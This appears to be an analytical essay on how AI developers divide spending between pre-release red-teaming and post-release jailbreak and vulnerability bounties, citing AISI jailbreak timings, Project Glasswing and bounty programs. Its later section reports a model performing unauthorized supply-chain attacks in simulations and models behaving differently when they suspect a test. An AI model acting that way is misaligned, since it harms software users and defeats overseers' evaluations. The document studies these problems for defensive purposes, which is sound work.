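### Does each fix make the next jailbreak harder to find?

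Rediscovery rates suggest that the pool of easy flaws in software is limited, but the pool of jailbreaks may be much larger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

A rough model shows why the size of the pool matters. Suppose a model has $n$ universal jailbreaks and a tester finds each of them at a rate of $r$ per hour. On average, the tester finds the first one after

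$$\frac{1}{nr}$$

hours. If there are 200 and the first takes seven hours, fixing ten of them raises the time to the next one to only 7.4 hours. If each fix also blocks nine related jailbreaks, the time doubles to 14 hours. How far each fix generalizes can therefore matter more than how many reports the developer buys.

This assumes all the jailbreaks are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, fixing those first would help more, as in Brady and colleagues' testing model.

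The results for GPT-6 Astra fit a mixture of the two. OpenAI retried previously reported cyber jailbreaks, along with systematic variations, and none produced a working exploit in its benchmark. Four private testing firms also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI seems to have reduced the number of familiar jailbreaks that still work, but it seems far from having found all the unfamiliar ones.

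When a model has many jailbreaks, searching for them brings a lower return both before and after release, because removing ten out of 200 helps only slightly. A large supply also strengthens the case for a third use of the money, building defenses that make whole classes of jailbreak fail. Most of the spending on those defenses has to come early.

### How many hours does an expert need?

AISI has published the best evidence on whether spending on safeguards makes attacks harder. Its testers pose as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

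AISI needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Its experts got past the first system with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, added a comparison between subject areas in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and OpenAI have since given figures for hacking.

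| Target | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| Comparison by subject, 2025 | Biological | 5 hours | Davies |
| Comparison by subject, 2025 | Other harmful content | 10 minutes | Davies |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |
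| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Hacking | Often within hours | OpenAI |

The rows don't form a single trend because they cover different subjects and because the GPT-5.6 testers, unlike real attackers, could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its decisions as they worked.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

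The comparison between the two systems supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because the systems may differ in many other ways. The comparison by subject is more convincing. In one case in AISI's report, a single model was much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference. Developers have put their strongest protections on biology, but part of the gap may come from the subject itself, since requests with few harmless uses are easier to block.

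AISI doesn't have figures for what each developer spent, so nobody can use its results to calculate how many hours of protection a dollar buys. The results also don't separate spending on testing from spending on the classifiers. AISI credits the improvement to better training, extra monitoring and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Testers or a bounty could supply only the last of these.

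At $75 an hour, the attack on the earlier system cost about $12.50 in expert time and the attack on the later one about $525, which is still low. A state or a criminal group could easily afford the increase. The improvement matters more for people without expert skills, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. The increase in attack time is a reason to spend money before release on strong safeguards for the few subjects where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

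### Fixes spread quickly, and so do jailbreaks

When a software vendor releases a patch, many customers take weeks to install it, and some never do. A developer that runs a model on its own servers still has to build the fix, but it can then change the safeguards for everyone at once.

This favors later spending, because the fix for a flaw reported after release protects everyone as soon as it is ready. It also reduces one benefit of a bounty, which is keeping reports secret. Gal-Or and colleagues note that if a vendor could fix flaws almost instantly, secrecy would matter much less, and the bounty would mainly help ethical hackers find flaws before attackers do.

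A jailbreak report can remain useful after the developer replaces the model. Atefi and colleagues point out that some software flaws become irrelevant because the component containing them is obsolete before any attacker finds them. AI developers replace their models within months, so jailbreaks would often become irrelevant in the same way if each worked on only one model. But jailbreaks can carry over to later versions, as Kuszmar's experience with Claude suggests, and a developer can use old reports to test and train the next model.

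In OpenAI's results on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts seeking the most dangerous biology help, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3 percent and the newer GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2 percent. For hacking, the figures were 59 and 91.5 percent. If the set contains many attempts that had worked on earlier models, the results probably overstate the improvement against new attempts. Even so, they suggest that a reward paid after one release can also contribute to testing before the next.

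The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, as did the two methods in the CERT Coordination Center's warning. A developer that pays for a report of such a jailbreak gets only part of the benefit, so it may offer too little. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models and would cost each company $20,000. No single company would pay $50,000 for the report, even though it would save the four of them $80,000 in total.

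### Do hunters find what attackers would use?

For browsers, Atefi and colleagues could compare bounty hunters' reports with flaws that attackers had exploited. No comparable public catalog seems to exist for jailbreaks, although attackers do use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks.

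Attackers who lose a jailbreak to a fix can also switch to another more easily than they could with most software flaws. A browser flaw may be the only way to attack a particular target, whereas any universal jailbreak will get an attacker much the same help. In the example with 200 equally findable jailbreaks, an attacker's next find has only a 5 percent chance of being one of the ten that hunters reported.

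Most attackers probably copy public jailbreaks rather than invent their own. AISI's expert used a public one to get past a leading system in ten minutes. If so, a developer can stop many attackers by blocking the ones already in circulation. It doesn't need a bounty for this, because its staff can collect public jailbreaks, try them on each model before release, and keep watching for new ones afterward.

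To defend against skilled attackers, the developer needs testers who can invent techniques. If it pays them before release, it can use what they learn to design the safeguards. Because attackers can easily switch from one jailbreak to another, this favors spending more of the budget before release and keeping a smaller continuing budget for monitoring what people publish.

### Grading a dangerous answer

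Software bounty programs already have to reject most of the reports they receive. The security company Sophos has paid for about one in five of the reports submitted since it opened its public program in December 2017 (1,343 of 7,091). But an engineer can usually check a software report by reproducing the flaw on a test machine.

Checking a biology jailbreak is harder because the model may have complied with a request and still given a useless answer. AISI notes that its own results measure compliance, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it. Someone with relevant expertise has to judge how much the answer would help, without trying it out. The developer also has to store and share these answers securely.

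By the earlier formula for a bounty's costs, if a developer receives 5.3 reports for every valid one and spends $150 checking each report, checking adds about $800 to the cost of a valid report. If a specialist instead spends four hours on each report at $200 an hour, checking adds about $4,200, which is small next to a $50,000 reward. The scarcity of qualified people is probably a bigger problem than their pay, since checking worthless reports takes them away from testing.

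Hacking jailbreaks are easier to check than biology jailbreaks because a computer can run the resulting code. OpenAI first tries reported hacking jailbreaks on a small set of exploit tasks, then runs the full benchmark on those that pass. A developer could therefore open a bounty for hacking jailbreaks to more people than a bounty for biology jailbreaks while spending the same amount on checking.

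For biology, the cost of grading is a reason to spend earlier, on expert testers and clear marking schemes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish these schemes in enough detail for an expert to tell whether a submission would qualify. Developers now grade reports against criteria that hunters can't see, and they have an incentive to understate the severity of a successful attack. A public scheme would make disputes easier to settle, but a fully detailed one might reveal dangerous information, so developers may have to share some details only with people they have vetted.

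### Harm that a fix can't undo

After a software breach, a company can often repair some of the damage by restoring systems from backups or replacing stolen passwords, but a developer can't take back dangerous instructions once a model has given them to someone.

Suppose a share $w$ of the harm from a jailbreak would happen before a hunter reports it and the developer fixes it, and the developer can later undo a share $u$ of that early harm. Finding the jailbreak before release prevents all of the harm. Finding it afterward prevents or reverses

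$$(1-w) + wu.$$

If a fifth of the harm comes early, the later find is worth 90 percent as much as the earlier one when half of that early harm is reversible and 80 percent as much when none of it is, a fairly small difference. But if 70 percent of the harm comes early, because attackers rush to try a new model, the later find's relative value drops from 65 percent when half of the early harm is reversible to 30 percent when none of it is.

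One answer from a model is unlikely to be enough to build a weapon. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to build one would need repeated help with the specific problems they ran into, so cutting them off partway could still stop them. AISI argues that safeguards are useful even if they only delay misuse, because governments and other defenders can prepare in the meantime.

Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to spend earlier. This reason is strongest for jailbreaks that would unlock complete, usable help in a single session, and weaker for those an attacker would need to use for months.

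### Credit, secrecy and a shared place to report

Many jailbreakers want public credit, and they can get it immediately by posting their method on social media. Attackers then learn of the method at the same time as the developer. A private bounty pays money instead, but usually requires the jailbreaker to keep the method secret. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's biology program need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

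Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made the same complaint. One said the work matched their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask.

Anthropic's program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 has nearly the opposite terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. If Anthropic published how many serious reports each program received, outsiders could roughly estimate how much hunters value credit, though the programs cover different subjects.

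If a developer can't give jailbreakers the credit they want, it has a reason to spend more of its budget before release, because they may publish whatever they find once the model is out. But the developer can get more from its bug bounty by changing the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that secrecy agreements cover the full prompts and harmful answers, and that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers what they found.

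In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to collect jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would vet the people who submit them, grade the jailbreaks on a common scale, and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers would stay silent for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes, then receive public credit and a reward paid by the participating companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

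The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the center's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part. Several large developers have also agreed to share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

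A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and the slowest developer to make a fix could delay publication for everyone. But it would address the problem of one company paying for a report that benefits four. This favors spending after release, because each reward could protect several companies' models.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can run a copy. Davies reported that these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. People with the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitors, according to AISI, and the developer can't patch their copies.

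For these models, the assumption that fixes reach users is almost entirely false. A bug hunter's report can help the developer with its next model or warn others about the risk, but it can't make existing copies safe. The developer should therefore spend nearly all of its safety budget before release. Testing refusals is of limited use if users can remove them, so it is more useful to test what the model could do without any safeguards, and to withhold the weights if those capabilities are too dangerous.

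Another option is to remove some harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns dangerous skills. AISI describes early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities, but it is unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice.

Open-weight models also reduce the value of safeguards on closed ones, because an attacker who can download an equally capable model gains little by jailbreaking a closed one. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

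If a comparable open model appears six months after a closed one, fixing a jailbreak in the closed model's first week protects people for almost six months, while fixing it in the fifth month protects them for about one month. This favors spending before release or very soon afterward. A bounty would still suit this timing fairly well if it attracted most of its reports in the first few weeks.

### When the model itself does the harm

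A model may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test for this. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated environment and switched off the classifiers that would normally block supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's programs rely on. The model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that it did so in 29.2 percent of the simulations.

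A bounty is badly suited to this kind of problem because one transcript shows that the model can misbehave but is little evidence of how often it does. At a rate of 29.2 percent, a hunter who ran the same simulation 100 times would have about 29 transcripts to submit, all showing the same tendency. OpenAI's public safety program normally requires a problem to appear at least half the time, so this one would not qualify unless OpenAI made an exception for its severity.

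A developer could instead pay for a new test that reveals a tendency in a model, and pay more if other people can reproduce the rate it measures. The developer would then be buying a measurement, which is closer to funding research than to paying for an ordinary bug report.

Rare misbehavior takes many tests to measure. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks based on its employees' past use. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehavior in 42 of them, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a tenth as many tasks, it would have expected about four flags for one model and seven for the other, too few to tell them apart. Few outside bug hunters have the computing budget for tests this large, and none have OpenAI's internal records.

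*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to learn more from a limited test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response once in a million queries. Counting bad responses in a test of 10,000 queries would have about a 1 percent chance of catching the problem, but a billion queries from users would produce about 1,000 dangerous responses.

Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each test query will produce the harmful behavior. Most of these probabilities may be tiny, but the largest tends to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They extended this pattern to forecast behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method worked for several behaviors, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power.

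Forecasting rare failures from test results strengthens the case for spending on pre-release testing, because a developer can learn about some of these failures before users encounter them. But even if a forecast can cover a thousand times as many queries as the test, a test of 10,000 queries would support a forecast for only 10 million, while a popular model may receive billions. The test queries also need to resemble what users will actually ask.

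Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 4.76 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75 percent in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where any model it compared had shown such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. But a model could suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

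For harmful tendencies, a developer should therefore spend most of its post-release budget on monitoring real use. OpenAI now monitors much of Astra's use with a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation when it detects serious misbehavior. The company warns that the system may miss some cases and that harm can occur before it pauses the conversation.

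## How does automated search change the split?

AI tools can make it cheaper for a developer to search its own product, for an outside hunter to find a flaw to report, and for an attacker to find one to exploit. If the developer's costs fall most, it can remove more flaws before release. If the hunters' costs fall most, the same reward brings in more reports. If the attackers' costs fall most, flaws that might have stayed hidden for years become urgent to fix, so pre-release testing and bug bounties are both worth more.

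Suppose all three fall equally. In the earlier example, staff would take two years to find a flaw and attackers eight, so attackers got there first one time in five. If AI makes both ten times as fast, those odds don't change. But if a repair still takes 81 days, the Chromium average for stable releases, the chance that attackers find the flaw while engineers work on the patch rises from about 3 percent to about 24 percent. The total risk that attackers find the flaw before the patch is ready rises from about 22 percent to 39 percent. Neither more testers nor higher rewards would shorten the repair.

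Defenders have had the best tools first. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but the company gives vetted professionals less restricted versions, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for the first tier of this access, but only organizations can apply for the tier that covers penetration testing. Many bounty hunters therefore have weaker tools than the companies whose products they test.

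Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports OpenAI's view that open-weight models with hacking abilities were only a few months behind the leading ones. A developer's advantage over attackers may therefore last only months, which favors using it before release.

### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total had a high or critical rating. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true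 impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic didn't say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed.

At Mozilla, automated search found more vulnerabilities than the bug bounty had, in far less time. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla's bounty had paid for 190 in the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied, though these may have been more serious on average.

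More is public about the open-source scanning, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The maintainers of open-source projects had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Anthropic had also confirmed many flaws that it hadn't yet reported, because it and its partners lacked the capacity.

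The number of fixes is in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, with 15 added since September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to different counting methods. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report.

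The larger count seems fairer, but it still shows a serious backlog. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put that count at 421 in early September, so maintainers patched about 26 flaws a week over the next two months. Anthropic's models added about 1,500 candidates a week over the same period. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws they already know of, if all of them are real.

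Anthropic's accuracy figures also need careful reading. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they checked, but they checked only 17 percent of the total. They counted real bugs as confirmed even if someone else had already reported them or the maintainer wouldn't fix them. Claude's severity ratings were less reliable. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

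Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November, out of 7,349 entries. VulnCheck argues that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If all the duplicates were independent finds, the rediscovery rate would be about 23 percent, more than twice the rate for stable browser releases. A higher rate would make sense if many people were using similar tools. But the jump is so sudden that it seems to come at least partly from duplicates being recorded late, and some duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice.

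The slow repairs may have more to do with volunteer projects than with AI. Over three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. Anthropic says this went faster largely because the companies didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. An AI developer fixing its own product doesn't have to either, though its engineers still have other work to do.

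### OpenAI's sprints

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used OpenAI's models to find, check and fix flaws in systems across the company. OpenAI charted the urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as finished, but its *Defense Factory* cautions that such a mark doesn't prove a fix is in place and independently verified.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's staff. The announcement came before the work, so it contains no results. If OpenAI publishes them, they could help show what outsiders add when everyone has the same tools, because anything that only Cathedral finds would have to come from its researchers' skill, where they chose to look, or luck.

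### Worthless reports and too many good ones

The same tools have strained bounty programs. Some receive too many reports of flaws that don't exist, and others receive reports of real flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority weren't valid. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the program has a fairly narrow focus and that Google's other bounties remain open. Google still accepts reports about the program's supply chain and expects to give an update in early 2027.

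Google had already begun requiring stronger proof in March, such as a reproduction in its fuzzing service for open-source projects, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Six months later, the requirement evidently hadn't been enough.

Meanwhile, Google was praising its own AI agents for finding bugs that people had missed (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The contrast is probably due to who has to deal with false alarms. When Google's staff run a model, they have to deal with its false alarms, so they have reason to filter them out. An outsider can submit a hundred guesses with almost no effort and leave Google to check them.

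Curl has had both problems. Its maintainers ended their paid bounty in January because of worthless reports, but reports kept coming. Since October 26, they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. This reduces the work of handling reports privately, but the less serious flaws are no longer kept secret.

The curl project still has to check the findings of better models. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that five "confirmed" findings from Mythos turned out, after hours of review, to include only one vulnerability, of low severity. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later open-source scanner, the project judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess 9. It had therefore confirmed 24 percent of the reports it had assessed. Cornelißen notes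 that these figures come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

Other programs have closed temporarily. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used software, stopped taking new reports after an influx of AI-assisted research. SecurityWeek describes the wider problem as more submissions than programs can handle.

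Requiring stricter proof does little to correct that imbalance, because even a perfectly documented flaw needs a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports for this reason. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet project aims to help with both problems. A human security engineer reviews every finding before it reaches a maintainer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an initial five-day sprint with the security company Trail of Bits, the project found hundreds of issues across 19 open-source projects and merged dozens of patches. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project also checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them.

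### A team that can check 50 reports a week

A small example shows why the remedy depends on the share of valid reports. Suppose a bounty receives 200 reports a week, its team can check 50, and its engineers can fix 20 flaws. If a share $q$ of the reports is valid and the team picks reports at random, the number of flaws fixed each week is the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min(50q,\ 20).$$

Suppose the vendor starts requiring a working demonstration, which removes 90 percent of the invalid reports but also 10 percent of the valid ones.

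| Each week | 5% valid | 60% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports received | 10 | 120 |
| Valid reports confirmed, no filter | 2.5 | 30 |
| Flaws fixed, no filter | 2.5 | 20 |
| Reports left after filter | 28 | 116 |
| Valid reports confirmed, with filter | 9 | about 47 |
| Flaws fixed, with filter | 9 | 20 |

At 5 percent, the vendor's problem is triage. The filter cuts the pile to a size the team can handle and more than triples the number of repairs, while hiring another team of the same size would only double it.

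At 60 percent, the filter produces more confirmed flaws but no more repairs. The backlog of confirmed, unfixed flaws grows by about 27 a week instead of 10, and more than half of the reports that pass the filter still go unread. The vendor should spend its next dollar on engineers who can write patches, or on sorting reports so that the 20 flaws it fixes are the most harmful. Raising the bounty would waste money, as would running another automated search, unless the search found worse flaws than those already waiting.

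Internal search can cause the same backlog. If the vendor's own model produces 200 candidates a week, someone still has to check and fix them. The advantage is that the vendor can pause the search, aim it at the most sensitive code, or have the model test its own findings before a person sees them. AI can also help with repair, as it did for the companies that patched their own code with Claude. OpenAI says patching vulnerabilities, rather than finding them, is now the bottleneck in software security, so tools that speed up patching could be more valuable than better search.

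Some of the backlog may also be temporary. Glasswing's partners were searching code that had built up over decades, and once they have cleared the old flaws, only those in new or changed code will be left to find. A vendor that hires permanent staff to handle the first year's reports may have more than it needs later. But each more capable model could find old flaws that the last one missed and create a new backlog.

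### Automated attacks on safeguards

AI developers also automate red teaming by having one model write and revise attacks on another. Their published results suggest that this finds real weaknesses before release, but not all of them.

Outsiders found jailbreaks for both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 even though the developers had run their own automated attacks. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts could see GPT-5.6's safety monitor at work, so their success may be due partly to better information as well as skill.

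GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI's own search found jailbreaks where four private testing firms had found none that qualified. A developer has unlimited access to its model and can keep searching for weeks, so it will sometimes find jailbreaks that outside testers on a short contract miss. None of these tests gave people and automated attackers the same target, information and budget, so the results can't show which finds more per dollar.

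Skilled people may add the most when they use automated tools, as the experts who got past Anthropic's two-stage classifiers did. It is unclear whether those experts did better than the bounty's participants because of their tools or their skill. But a bounty that limits automation, as the one before Fable 5's launch did, is a poor guide to what an attacker without those limits could do.

Allowing automation would bring in more reports, so the developer would need a cheap way to check them, which is harder to find for biology than for hacking. In the earlier example, a specialist spends four hours on each report at $200 an hour. At that rate, grading 200 candidate biology jailbreaks would take 800 hours and cost $160,000, whether they came from bounty hunters or the developer's own automated attacker. Biology testing could therefore reach the triage limit much sooner than hacking tests.

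Fixing jailbreaks may be less of a bottleneck than fixing software flaws. Each software flaw usually needs its own patch, whereas a developer can train one classifier on hundreds of jailbreaks. A large batch of similar jailbreaks can therefore be useful training data, although similar reports would be a nuisance in a software bounty. The developer is then limited by how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks.

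### Does cheap internal search make bounties redundant?

The case for dropping bounties is that if a developer can search its product with a model for less than the cost of rewards and triage, it has little reason to pay outsiders for the same flaws. Google seems to accept part of this argument, since it has cut Chrome rewards and frozen its open-source program.

But Google has also raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and prioritized types of flaw that AI tools find harder, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google expects its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the previous year's record of $17.1 million. OpenAI raised its rewards too, and its bounty runs alongside an automated system, described by Pogorelec, in which engineers use the company's models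 to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes. Both companies have excellent internal tools and still choose to pay outsiders. Their decisions don't show how well that spending works, though, and rising payouts may partly reflect hunters using AI to find more of the same kinds of flaws.

Cheap internal search also reduces hunters' income, because a bounty usually pays nothing for a flaw that staff already know about. Suppose staff used to know of 20 percent of the valid flaws that hunters reported, and automated search raises this to 70 percent. Hunters now get paid for 30 percent of their valid finds instead of 80 percent. Unless their own tools make them faster, the developer has to multiply its reward by about 2.7 to keep their income the same. It would then spend the same amount on rewards for three-eighths as many new flaws.

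If the bounty was only just worth its cost before, those remaining flaws would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful on average to justify it now. They might not be, because an attacker with similar AI will probably also miss a flaw that the developer's AI misses, so the flaw could be rare without being very dangerous. Finding the remaining flaws is worth most when attackers have skills or tools that the developer lacks, as the best jailbreakers seem to.

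What counts as hard for AI also changes quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models solved 27 percent of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76 percent that November. A developer that pays extra for flaws its tools can't find may be paying for flaws that its next model would find cheaply. That can still be worthwhile if attackers would otherwise find them first, but the developer needs to revise its reward list often.

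The evidence therefore favors narrowing bounties over abolishing them. To decide how far to narrow them, a developer can run its automated search on the version of the product that each successful hunter attacked, without using the hunter's report. If the search finds most of the reported flaws of a given type within a few days, the developer can stop paying for that type and run the search earlier. If the search keeps missing them, hunters are still finding flaws that the developer can't yet find itself.
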